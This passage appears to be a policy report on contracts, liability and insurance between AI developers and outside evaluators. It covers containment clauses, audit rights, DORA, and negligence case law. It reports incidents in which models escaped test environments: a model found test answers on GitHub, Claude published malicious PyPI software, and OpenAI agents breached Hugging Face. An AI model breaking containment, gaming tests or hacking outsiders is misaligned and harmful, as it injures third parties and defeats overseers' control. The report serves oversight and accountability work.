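| Inspection | Brook refuses or restricts a visit | At once, if Halden asks for one |
| Indemnity | Brook won't cover Halden's losses | Halden sends a claim |
| Liability cap | Brook or Halden disputes how much it owes | A claim exceeds the limit |
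| Insurance | Brook's policy lapses or excludes the work | Halden reads the policy, or the insurer rejects a claim |
| Suspension | Brook keeps testing after an order to stop | Halden's servers still receive queries |
| Exit | Brook withholds records, or old accounts stay open | Halden requests the records and tries the old logins |

The scope clause also protects Brook, whose work breaks Halden's ordinary terms of use. Halden promises not to ban or sue testers who stay within agreed limits, which lawyers call a safe harbour. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that a developer may want proof during the test that the evaluator is complying. Halden could get this proof by reading every prompt, but it would then learn Brook's test questions and could train its next model to pass. It could instead monitor account names, query counts and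 alerts without reading the prompts.

The contract's scope terms should bind the developer too. Brundage and colleagues report that when their servers are overloaded, providers sometimes switch to a weaker version of a model without telling the evaluator. To detect this, Brook could ask the model the same 50 questions every morning and look for a sudden change in the answers.

A security baseline covers Brook's systems in general, while proof of containment covers one environment on a particular day. The containment clause needs precise wording. Robinson describes a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in an environment with no general internet access. The testing firm, Frontier Security, had allowed access to a few sites for maintaining software packages, including GitHub, where the model found the answers to the test. A clause against "unrestricted internet access"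 would not have covered this setup. Halden's contract should list every address the environment may reach, and require Brook to check what the model can fetch from each one and to try connecting to others. If Halden withholds the model's access key until it has the results of these checks, it will notice if Brook skips them.

The American law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that stored logs are a control only if a person or an automated alarm monitors them. The logging clause should specify who reads the logs, how often, and what triggers an alarm. It should also require that logs be kept long enough to investigate incidents discovered late. Anthropic's fourth incident dated from January, but staff noticed the missing transcripts only in August, so under a 90-day retention period they would already have been deleted. American courts can penalise a party that carelessly loses electronic evidence,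 as Robinson explains, but the duty to preserve it starts only when the party should expect litigation. A firm that doesn't know about an incident has no reason to expect litigation over it.

Halden can require Brook to impose the same duties on its subcontractors. Halden can't enforce those duties directly, so Brook should also remain responsible for whatever its subcontractors do.

Deletion clauses are hard to enforce because nobody can prove that no copy exists. Hurel and colleagues recall that in 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the whole model, weights included, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A certificate of deletion would have been worthless after that. It is safer to let Brook use the model on Halden's servers, through accounts that expire automatically. Halden can then also suspend a test without waiting for Brook to comply.

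Insurance policies need a close reading because some exclude intentional acts or unauthorised access to computers, and Brook's work is instructing models to break into computers. Its insurer could refuse to pay even if Brook holds a valid certificate.

### The terms that DORA requires

DORA, the EU's law on technology risk in finance, is the fullest public model of mandatory contract terms, though it doesn't cover agreements between AI developers and evaluators. Under Articles 28 to 30, a bank that hires a technology supplier remains fully responsible for meeting its own legal duties. Before signing, it must investigate the supplier's suitability, security standards and any conflicts of interest.

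Article 30 requires every contract with a technology supplier to describe the service, state whether the supplier may subcontract important parts of it, and name the countries where the work will be done and the data kept. The supplier must protect the data, return it if the supplier goes out of business, and cooperate with the bank's regulators. It must also help with an incident for free or at a price set beforehand. An AI developer could usefully copy this last term, because if a model escapes from Brook's environment, Halden will need Brook's network records that day, and negotiating a fee could delay them.

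Contracts for critical or important functions must also set measurable performance targets and require the supplier to report anything that could seriously affect the service. The supplier must agree to maintain and test contingency plans and to take part in the bank's simulated attacks. The contract must also let the bank monitor and inspect the supplier, and give the bank time to move elsewhere when the contract ends.

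Under Article 28, the bank must be able to end the contract after a serious breach or when there is evidence of weaknesses in how the supplier manages risk or protects data. With an equivalent right, Halden could end its contract with Brook if it discovered that Brook never tests its network boundary, even if no model had ever got out.

Article 30 mostly covers what the bank can see, what help it can demand and whether it can leave. It does not require an indemnity, insurance or a minimum level of liability. These priorities also make sense for frontier AI, because compensation can't undo the theft of a model's weights.

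Article 29 requires banks to consider whether they could easily replace a supplier and whether long chains of subcontractors would prevent them from monitoring the work. Every bank must also keep a register of its technology contracts and give it to its regulator on request. The regulator can compare the registers to see which banks use the same supplier, which a single bank can't see. If AI developers had kept such registers, a regulator could have seen how many of them relied on Irregular before anyone found the open connection.

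### Audit rights, pooled audits and borrowed reports

For important functions, Article 30 requires "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the bank, anyone it appoints and its regulator. They may copy documents critical to the supplier's operations, whereas the American examiners who visited Amazon in 2019 could only read documents on Amazon's laptops. Article 30 also bars other contracts and internal policies from impeding these rights.

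If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance. Evaluators would need this exception, because the server that ran Halden's model may also hold transcripts from a competitor's unreleased model. Halden's inspector needs to see the network settings and the list of accounts, but not the competitor's transcripts.

Audit rights often go unused because inspections cost money and can annoy the supplier. DORA partly addresses this by requiring the bank to decide in advance which areas it will inspect and how often. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), which adds detail to DORA, also requires the bank to identify the senior manager or role responsible for monitoring these contracts, so there is someone to ask if an inspection never happens.

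The same rules allow pooled audits, in which several customers inspect a supplier together or send one auditor on behalf of all. If an inspection occupies a small evaluator's staff for two weeks, separate inspections by four developers would take up eight weeks of the year, while a pooled audit would take two. An independent auditor could also examine machines that the customers share without revealing one customer's secrets to another.

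The drawback of a shared audit is that every customer relies on one inspection, much as Irregular's customers relied on one test environment. If the auditor misses an open connection, none of the customers learns of it. Developers could share the expensive annual audit and each run their own connection test, which takes minutes, before their evaluations.

A bank may also use certifications and audit reports that the supplier provides, but it may not rely on them alone over time. The Commission sets eight conditions, and Halden could apply them to Brook's SOC 2 report:

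1. Halden is satisfied with Brook's plan for audits.
2. The report covers the systems and controls that Halden considers important.
3. Halden reads each report thoroughly and checks that it isn't out of date.
4. Future reports will cover the key systems too.
5. Halden is satisfied that the auditor is capable.
6. The auditor follows recognised standards and tests whether the main controls work.
7. Halden can ask Brook to extend the report to other systems.
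8. Halden keeps the right to inspect Brook itself, alone or with other customers.

A report that left out Brook's test network would fail the second condition. Halden could then have the network added next year under the seventh condition, or inspect it now under the eighth.

Even a legal right can be difficult to use. According to DORA's preamble, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), financial firms had often struggled to get suitable terms and to enforce audit rights they already had. Suppliers have not always welcomed the terms DORA requires, either. Someone complained to EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, that unrestricted access seemed to conflict with a law on communications services, and someone else asked ESMA, the securities supervisor, whether suppliers could charge customers merely for signing the new terms. ESMA rejected the second question without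 settling it. The question suggests, but does not establish, that some suppliers were asking for money. A bank can at least tell such a supplier that the terms are compulsory, whereas a developer that asks an evaluator or cloud provider for the same rights has only its bargaining power.

### The published terms of Amazon and NIST

Amazon publishes a standard customer agreement for its cloud, with an addendum on personal data. The *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement*, a template published by the American standards agency NIST, covers research in which developers let NIST test their chatbots.

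| Term | Amazon's standard terms | NIST's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Amazon uses customers' content only to provide its services or obey the law | Research on risks and effects, but not oversight or certification |
| Incident notice | "Without undue delay" for breaches of personal data | None |
| Inspection | Amazon hires an outside auditor and shares reports in confidence | None |
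| Deletion | Customers normally have 30 days after closing an account to retrieve content | Within 60 days of the project's end, except for one archived copy |
| Liability | Generally capped at the previous 12 months' fees for the service | Federal law on claims against the government |
| Ending | Amazon must normally give 30 days' notice, but can suspend a risky account at once | Either side can leave with 30 days' notice |

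Terms written for ordinary customers can leave out protections that matter to an AI developer. In its notice clause, Amazon promises to report breaches of personal data, but a model's weights are not normally personal data, so the clause might not cover their theft. The largest developers presumably negotiate their own contracts, but a small evaluator that rents a few servers probably accepts the standard terms. If Brook does so and pays $300,000 a year, Amazon's liability to Brook would normally be capped at $300,000, however much Halden's model is worth.

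NIST's agreement suits low-stakes work. The chatbots give advice on television programmes, meals and travel routes, and they run on the developer's servers. NIST receives login credentials and some connecting software, but not the model. A firm that copied this agreement for a cyber evaluation would have no terms on containment, incident notice, inspection or insurance.

The agreement does have some good terms. NIST remains responsible for work it passes to contractors, and it can publish anonymised conversations and its own analysis without asking the developer. The developer may not use the work to claim government endorsement. A commercial contract can be much more restrictive. Snorkel AI, which sells evaluations of language models, lets its customers use the report for "internal business purposes". That is fine for a company choosing a chatbot, but a frontier developer that accepted such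 a term might need permission to show the report to a regulator.

### A connection that nobody knows is open

Suppose Brook runs 1,000 hacking exercises a day for 60 days with Halden's model. The contract specifies a sealed network, but a wrong setting leaves the machines connected to the internet, and neither firm knows. One run in 500 contacts an outside address, usually harmlessly, and one in 20,000 breaks into a real organisation's system. If nobody notices during the 60 days, the firms should expect three break-ins.

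| Clause | When it would expose the fault | Break-ins expected by then |
|---|---|---|
| Connection test before the first run | Before the evaluation | 0 |
| Live monitor that halts every run after any outside contact | Probably the first day | 0.025 at most |
| Monthly review of a tenth of the network logs | Day 30 | 1.5 |
| Annual inspection, due after the evaluation | After day 60 | 3 |
| Notice within 24 hours of discovering an incident | Never by itself | 3 |
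| Indemnity | Never by itself | 3 |

The live monitor does so well because harmless contacts are 40 times as common as break-ins, so a harmless one will probably trigger it first. The log review also benefits from this difference. By day 30, about 60 runs will have contacted the internet, and a reviewer who reads a random tenth of the logs is almost certain to see at least one of them (1 − 0.9^60). Both measures depend on the contract classifying every unexpected connection as an incident, because Brook would lose most of the warning if it waited for signs of an attack.

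The notice period starts only when someone detects the incident. If a victim complains on day 90, a 24-hour clause requires Brook to tell Halden by day 91, and a 72-hour clause by day 93. In the real case, the fault likewise went undetected for months. Anthropic had identified the first three incidents by 24 July and notified Irregular on 27 July, so a 24-hour duty would have saved about two days. Prompt notice is still worth requiring, because those two days mattered to Irregular's other customers. But a clause that binds only the evaluator would not have helped, because Anthropic, the developer, was the one giving notice.

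The wording of the containment duty determines when Halden can first detect a breach. If Brook has promised only "reasonable care", the two firms may find themselves arguing after the third break-in about what was reasonable. If Brook has promised to test the boundary each morning and send Halden the result, Halden knows something is wrong on the first morning that no result arrives. To check Brook's results independently, Halden can also put up its own web page and have an employee try to open it from inside the environment.

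An indemnity moves a cost from one party to another without reducing it. Suppose each of the three victims spends $2 million on investigation and repairs, and Halden reimburses them. Brook has promised to indemnify Halden, but its liability is capped at its fee of $600,000, so Halden recovers a tenth of the $6 million and bears the rest.

Removing the cap wouldn't necessarily help, because Brook may not have $6 million. It might also make testing impossible for small firms, since one wrong setting could bankrupt them. A fairer contract would set the cap at the amount of insurance Brook can buy and remove it if Brook knowingly skips a required check. Brook would then have a strong reason to do the checks without risking the whole firm on an honest mistake. Halden should also bear some of the loss, because if it can pass the entire cost to Brook, it has less reason to look at the test results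 before handing over the model.

### Terms that nobody can enforce

Some breaches of contract leave no evidence. Brook's staff may agree not to use what they learn about Halden's methods when they work for a competitor, but they can't forget it, and Halden can't see whether they use it. Halden could instead bar them from working for a direct competitor for six months, which it can check against a list of names. In a field with a few hundred specialists, this rule would keep some of them from useful work.

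Other rights, such as the right to leave an evaluator, are easy to verify but hard to use. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with Irregular after the incidents, and a developer with no other evaluator can't credibly threaten to leave. DORA requires banks to have and test exit plans for important services. Halden could give a second evaluator a tenth of its cyber tests, so that at least one other firm knew how to run them. This would cost more and expose the model to more people, but it would let Halden credibly threaten to leave Brook.

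A small developer may have little bargaining power with a large cloud provider, which can insist on its standard terms. When a frontier developer negotiates with a non-profit evaluator, the evaluator is usually the weaker side because it needs access to the model. Standard contracts could help the weaker side in both cases. DORA's preamble encourages contract clauses written by public authorities, according to Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022). For AI, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests contract templates so that firms don't have to draft every agreement themselves. A template would also show when a developer had removed a clause. But a developer could still refuse to sign, and a template written only by developers could make weak terms look normal.

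The people a model attacks have no say in the contract and probably can't see it. Amazon's agreement, like many others, expressly denies outsiders any right to enforce it. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to ask whether their suppliers must tell them about incidents that begin in another firm's test environment. That may help a company that has a contract with the developer, but many victims won't have one.

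Halden and Brook's contract could give any organisation that the model breaks into an enforceable right to prompt notice, a technical account of the attack and preservation of the relevant logs. English law has let outsiders enforce a contract term since 1999 if the contract allows it, and American courts recognise similar rights when the parties intended them. Neither firm has much commercial reason to offer this. A liability cap restricts only what Halden and Brook can claim from each other, so it wouldn't limit a victim's separate claim for negligence.

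### Confidentiality clauses that silence an evaluator

Suppose that on day 20 Brook's analyst finds that the model has stolen passwords from a hospital's booking system. The contract treats everything about the test as Halden's confidential information and requires Halden's written consent before Brook tells anyone else. Brook notifies Halden the same day, but Halden's lawyers take three weeks to decide what to say. The stolen passwords still work during those weeks, and Brook would break the contract by warning the hospital.

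Nobody in this story needs to have bad intentions. Halden has good reasons for confidentiality, since Brook knows how the model behaves without safeguards. The contracts that Hurel and colleagues recommend would require evaluators to report dangerous abilities to the developer within a set number of hours. Their list doesn't include a duty to notify the victim of an attack by a model, so a contract could follow all their advice and still leave the hospital uninformed.

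Halden and Brook can avoid this with a carve-out, an exception to the duty of confidence. The carve-out would let Brook immediately tell victims when the attack took place, how the model got in, what it took and which passwords to change. The hospital can protect itself without knowing how Halden built the model or removed its safeguards.

A second carve-out would let Brook give information to named regulators without Halden's consent and without warning Halden first. A regulator with legal powers can often demand documents despite a confidentiality clause, but it has to know they exist. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators raise serious concerns with a senior safety employee at the developer, then with its board or another oversight body, and go to the government if the developer's own procedures have failed. That order suits a dispute over weak monitoring but is too slow for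 an attack in progress, so a contract should let Brook skip the earlier steps in an emergency.

Brook may still say nothing because it wants Halden's next contract, so its employees need their own exception to the confidentiality terms. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects employees and individual contractors who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law. Releasing a dangerous model might not violate any law. NIST's agreement preserves existing whistleblower rights but creates no new ones, so the same wording in a private contract could give Brook's staff very little protection. A stronger clause would cover any good-faith report to a named public body about a serious danger, and forbid both Halden and Brook from punishing the person who made it.

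Under these exceptions, an employee could misjudge a danger, or an official could leak a way around the model's safeguards. Developers might respond by showing evaluators less. Halden can limit these risks by naming the bodies that may receive reports and setting up secure channels to them. For published reports, Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive details and leave the evaluator in control of the text.

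A carve-out isn't enough for the hospital, because it only permits Brook to speak. The contract should require both firms to make sure a victim hears about a break-in within 24 hours of either firm finding it, even if Halden's lawyers haven't finished.

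## Liability to outsiders harmed by a test or a faulty audit

If Halden's model breaks into a hospital during a test at Brook, the hospital has to hire investigators and rebuild servers, even if both firms warn it promptly. It has no contract with either firm, so it would have to claim under tort law, which covers harm between parties who may never have dealt with each other. A customer who relies on an unsound report by Brook when buying Halden's product has a harder case, because courts have been wary of letting strangers sue over a document that an auditor wrote for someone else.

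### Negligence in a test

To win a negligence claim, the hospital must show that a firm owed it a duty of care, that the firm was careless, that the carelessness caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

Carelessness may be the easiest part to prove. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. In the earlier example of Brook's open network, the expected loss from a day's 1,000 runs is $100,000 (0.05 break-ins at $2 million each), while testing the connection takes one employee a few minutes.

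Causation is harder to prove when an attack reaches its victim indirectly. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, including one at a security company that Claude had no information about. Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and malware on a public registry predictably reaches strangers. That would weaken any argument by a defendant that nobody could have foreseen this particular victim.

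The victim's own carelessness, such as the weak passwords that let Claude into some systems, can also reduce the damages it recovers. If a court put 20 per cent of the fault on the hospital, most American states would let it recover $1.6 million of a $2 million loss.

The most serious obstacle is that courts often reject negligence claims for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or damage to property. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses that lost trade when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. If a model corrupted a hospital's records, the hospital could argue that the model damaged its property. If the model only copied the records, that argument would be weaker, and a careless firm might owe the hospital nothing.

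The hospital also needs evidence. Lowenstein Sandler observes that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, the responsible party held the main records and reviewed them only after an outside event. A court can order a defendant to hand over its logs, but the hospital must first know whom to sue.

### When a developer pays for its tester's mistake

A client is not normally liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor. But Halden would be liable for its own carelessness if it chose an incompetent tester, gave wrong instructions, or supplied a model with reduced safeguards without checking the network.

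Courts also make exceptions for dangerous work. In *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin* (1934), a company had hired photographers to take pictures inside an English cinema, and the magnesium powder they ignited for light set fire to the curtains. The Court of Appeal held the company liable because the work was inherently dangerous. English judges have since narrowed this exception, but American law has a similar one. It may well cover running a model that has no safeguards and has been told to hack.

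If both firms are at fault, joint liability matters most when one of them can't pay. Suppose a court assigns 60 per cent of the hospital's $2 million loss to Brook and 40 per cent to Halden, and Brook has only $300,000. Under joint and several liability, the hospital can collect the full $2 million from Halden, which can then try to recover Brook's share. If each firm owes only its own share, the hospital gets $800,000 from Halden and $300,000 from Brook, and bears the other $900,000. California keeps joint liability for economic losses such as repair bills, but many other states have restricted it.

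### Why computer-crime laws fit badly

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. It also lets victims sue. A person who did what these models did would probably have broken this law. But a prosecutor can't charge a model, and nobody at Irregular or its customers appears to have wanted a model to enter a real company's systems.

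In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) see a way around this. They point to a provision that covers someone who accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that disabling a model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to outside networks could be reckless.

However, that provision requires intentional access, and recklessness is enough only for the damage. Their two main precedents don't show that reckless access is enough. Robert Morris, whose conviction an appeals court upheld in 1991, had released a worm designed to enter other people's computers. Porsche, the defendant in a 2021 civil case, had deliberately sent a software update to its customers' cars. Neither had been trying to keep a program inside a sealed network. The CFAA also bars civil claims under it for the negligent design of software, and a developer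 would surely cite that bar.

Wilful blindness is a more promising argument against a firm that has had warnings. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains that someone who deliberately avoids confirming a fact can count as knowing it. Brook's staff weren't wilfully blind if they had no suspicion that the network was open, but they may have been if they saw unexplained outside traffic and decided to stop reading the logs. The law firm considers criminal intent hard to prove when neither the developer nor the operator anticipated the attack, but says that ignored warnings or disabled safeguards could change that.

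It also discusses Amazon's civil suit against Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. A court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the order is on hold during an appeal. The judge relied heavily on Amazon's claim that Perplexity continued the access after Amazon had expressly refused permission. A tester whose model accidentally enters an outsider's system has usually received no such refusal.

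British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to gain unauthorised access. The firm asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious cyber harm should be an offence. Criminalising negligence could make testers afraid to report their own accidents. A narrower offence, covering only firms that continue after clear warnings, would reduce that risk.

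A California law passed in 2025 stops defendants in civil cases from avoiding liability merely by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The hospital would still have to prove its case against the people and companies behind the model.

### Lawsuits and official action in 2026

By mid-November, no company breached by a model appeared to have sued, and no settlement had become public. In August, Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer Martin's questions about whether victims were considering legal action or whether law enforcement had contacted the firms. Blunt Rochester asked Meta how it notifies and assists organisations its models breach, but not whether it compensates them.

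States and non-profits have brought the known cases, mostly over OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party (National Law Review, *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*). On 12 November, non-profits asked a California court to freeze advanced AI development at five companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (Atkins, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*, 2026).

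Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law and Unfair Competition Law. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that OpenAI's staff caused the unauthorised access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

LASST, which was not itself hacked, says it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. This argument has some legal support. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation's diverted staff time could count as a loss under the Unfair Competition Law. LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access, which would not compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI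 calls the suit "completely without merit".

California itself sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If that is true, a hospital with ordinary lawyers could expect great difficulty getting the records.

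California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but an injunction or an order to surrender profits would probably matter more. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

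The state and LASST cases concern test environments that OpenAI ran itself, so they are unlikely to settle how a court would divide fault between a developer and an outside tester such as Irregular.

### The arrests at an Iowa courthouse

A tester can also face legal trouble even when its client has agreed to everything it did. In September 2019, the administrators of Iowa's state courts hired the security firm Coalfire to test several buildings. Two of its employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse at night and set off the alarm. When deputies arrived, they showed them a letter of authorisation from the state. The county sheriff had the two employees arrested anyway, saying that the state had no authority to permit a break-in at a county building.

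DeMercurio and Wynn spent the night in jail on burglary charges. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. The men sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the state could authorise the test. But a signature from the county beforehand would probably have prevented the dispute, which lasted more than six years.

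A client can authorise tests only of what it controls. Halden can let Brook attack Halden's model and accounts, but if these run on Corvane's cloud, Brook needs Corvane's permission before it attacks the underlying machines. The Coalfire testers had permission from an organisation that used the building, but neither Halden nor Brook has any authority to let a model enter the hospital's systems. A contract that permits "realistic attacks" is therefore no defence against the hospital's claim.

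### Relying on someone else's audit

Suppose Brook skips half of its tests but still reports that Halden's medical assistant protects patient records. A clinic reads the report, buys the assistant and loses money when it leaks records. Halden paid for the report, so whether the clinic can sue Brook depends on how far Brook's duty extends beyond its client.

American courts long followed *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified accounts that showed a rubber importer, Fred Stern, to be worth about $1 million when it was insolvent. The auditors supplied 32 copies of the balance sheet, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders, though not which ones. Ultramares lent Stern money relying on one of the copies and lost it.

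Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim because he feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Otherwise, one mistake in a balance sheet could bankrupt an auditor through claims from people it had never heard of. But he allowed a claim for fraud, which could cover an auditor who certified accounts without genuine belief in them. If Brook signed a report without doing any tests, the clinic might have a claim even under this strict rule.

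The leading British case is *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity and then took it over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo said the company had lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed no duty to investors deciding whether to buy shares, because they had audited the accounts so that shareholders as a body could supervise the company's managers. Under *Caparo*, a duty of care exists only if the harm is foreseeable, the relationship between the parties is close enough, and imposing the duty is fair, just and reasonable.

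The clinic would therefore have a stronger claim if Brook had known that Halden would give the clinic the report to help it decide whether to buy. If the clinic had just found the report online, it would probably lose. Brook could also state that only Halden may rely on its findings, and English courts have often respected such disclaimers.

Courts are more willing to protect people who suffer physical injury. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), a passenger was injured when a home-built aircraft crashed after an inspector had certified it as fit to fly. The English Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty of care, whether or not the passenger had read the certificate. In 1995, the House of Lords had refused to hold a non-profit ship-inspection society liable for cargo that sank after the society's surveyor let a damaged ship sail. The judges worried partly that liability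 would burden a body that worked for the public good, and METR could make a similar argument.

These limits protect auditors from ruin, but they leave many people who use an audit without a claim. Legislators can specify who may sue. Two years after *Ultramares*, the US Congress gave investors a claim against auditors over false statements in the documents companies file to sell new securities. An auditor can defend itself by showing that it investigated reasonably. A similar rule for AI could name the customers entitled to rely on an audit and limit the total they can recover.

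### The certifier of the PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants to at least 300,000 women worldwide. European law required an outside body to approve its quality system, so PIP hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. In March 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP had filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. The company collapsed, and in 2013 a court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud. Many women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland because it could still pay.

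TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP hid the industrial silicone before visits. Purchase records could have exposed the fraud by showing that PIP bought too little approved gel for the implants it sold.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, and the German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what a certifier had to do. In February 2017, the EU court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But once a certifier had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court said certifiers' work was meant to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients could claim. Germany's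 Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but accepted in a 2020 case that a certifier could in principle be liable.

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found it liable to more than 1,600 women and ordered interim payments of €3,000 each. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. In May 2021, more than 11 years after the discovery, the Paris Court of Appeal again found TÜV Rheinland negligent, but rejected claims over implants fitted before September 2006.

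An AI auditor could be in the same position as TÜV Rheinland if it reads only what the developer provides during scheduled visits. Under the 2017 ruling's approach, its duty would grow if it saw a warning sign, such as a computing bill far too large for the training runs the developer had reported. That approach is reasonable, but it gives auditors an incentive not to look at the bill. European law now requires certifiers of medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, which reduces that incentive.

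### When a firm has too little to lose

The women could sue TÜV Rheinland because it was a large company. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed the opposite case, a firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause and so has too little reason to prevent it.

Suppose Brook's tests have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 million of harm, and a $1 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.2 per cent. The precaution would reduce the expected harm by $4 million a year, from $5 million to $1 million, so it is well worth buying. But if Brook has only $20 million to lose, its own expected loss falls from $200,000 to $40,000, and it won't spend $1 million to save $160,000. The precaution pays for itself for Brook only if it has at least $125 million at stake ($1 million divided by 0.008).

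| Arrangement | At stake for whoever decides | Yearly saving from the precaution | Would the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brook alone | $20 million | $160,000 | No |
| Brook plus a $50 million policy with premiums that reflect its precautions | $70 million | $560,000 | No |
| A legal minimum of $125 million in capital | $125 million | $1 million | Just barely |
| Full insurance with premiums that reflect precautions | $500 million | $4 million | Yes |
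| Full insurance with a fixed premium | Nothing | $0 | No |
| Joint liability with a wealthy developer | $500 million between them | $4 million | Yes, if the developer can check |

Insurance works only if the insurer can check whether Brook takes the precaution, and charges less if it does. With a fixed premium, Brook would have even less reason to be careful than without insurance. Brook also wouldn't buy full cover voluntarily, because even with the precaution, a fair premium would be $1 million a year, for a loss that costs Brook itself only $40,000 a year on average. The law or Halden would have to require the policy and its terms. PIP had liability insurance, but it covered only women treated in France.

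A minimum capital requirement would give Brook a reason to be careful, but few specialist evaluators could meet it. Even if Irregular still had all $80 million it raised, the precaution would save it only $640,000 a year.

Joint liability is the best of these remedies for a dangerous test. A large developer could pay the damages and make the precaution a condition of supplying the model. Joint liability works much less well for an audit. If Halden had to pay for every mistake in Brook's report, it would have good reason to demand control over the report. An auditor needs its own insurance and an outside inspector.

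### Small evaluators and safe harbours

Heavy liability could drive out the small evaluators that are most independent of developers. In the example, full insurance and the precaution together cost $2 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit brings in $300,000 to $600,000, so Brook would need all the fees from about three to seven audits to cover that. METR, which charges no fees for such work, would have to find the money elsewhere. If such organisations stopped testing, developers would do more of it themselves, and the public would lose a check on developers' claims.

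The Paris Convention of 1960 addresses a similar problem in nuclear law. It generally makes the operator of a nuclear plant the only party liable to victims of an accident, even if a supplier caused it. Small suppliers therefore don't each need insurance against a disaster. An equivalent rule would make Halden pay the hospital and leave Brook responsible to Halden under their contract. Brook would then have less reason to fear claims from victims, so Halden would have to check Brook's precautions.

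A safe harbour in a contract protects Brook from Halden, but not from prosecutors or other companies. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar) describes a working paper in which 23 AI experts called for legal and technical protection for good-faith evaluation and red-teaming. The case for such protection is strong, because it is unclear how the CFAA applies to someone who tricks a chatbot into ignoring its instructions. Fear of a lawsuit may stop researchers from reporting dangerous flaws without deterring criminals from exploiting them.

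Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The policy doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state prosecutors, and the charges against Coalfire's testers came under state law. Portugal went further in December 2025 by writing an exemption into its cybercrime law. To qualify, researchers must report flaws promptly, avoid damage and delete the data they collect soon after the flaw is fixed.

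A safe harbour should protect testers from prosecution and from developers that dislike their findings, but it shouldn't cancel the hospital's claim. The law could limit what a small tester owes if it had checked its network and kept its logs, and make the developer pay the rest. This would encourage cheap precautions but not expensive ones. Brook expects to lose $200,000 a year without the $1 million precaution, so it would save only that much even if the precaution freed it from all liability. Halden would therefore have to pay for the precaution.

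## Legal mandates and embedded evaluators

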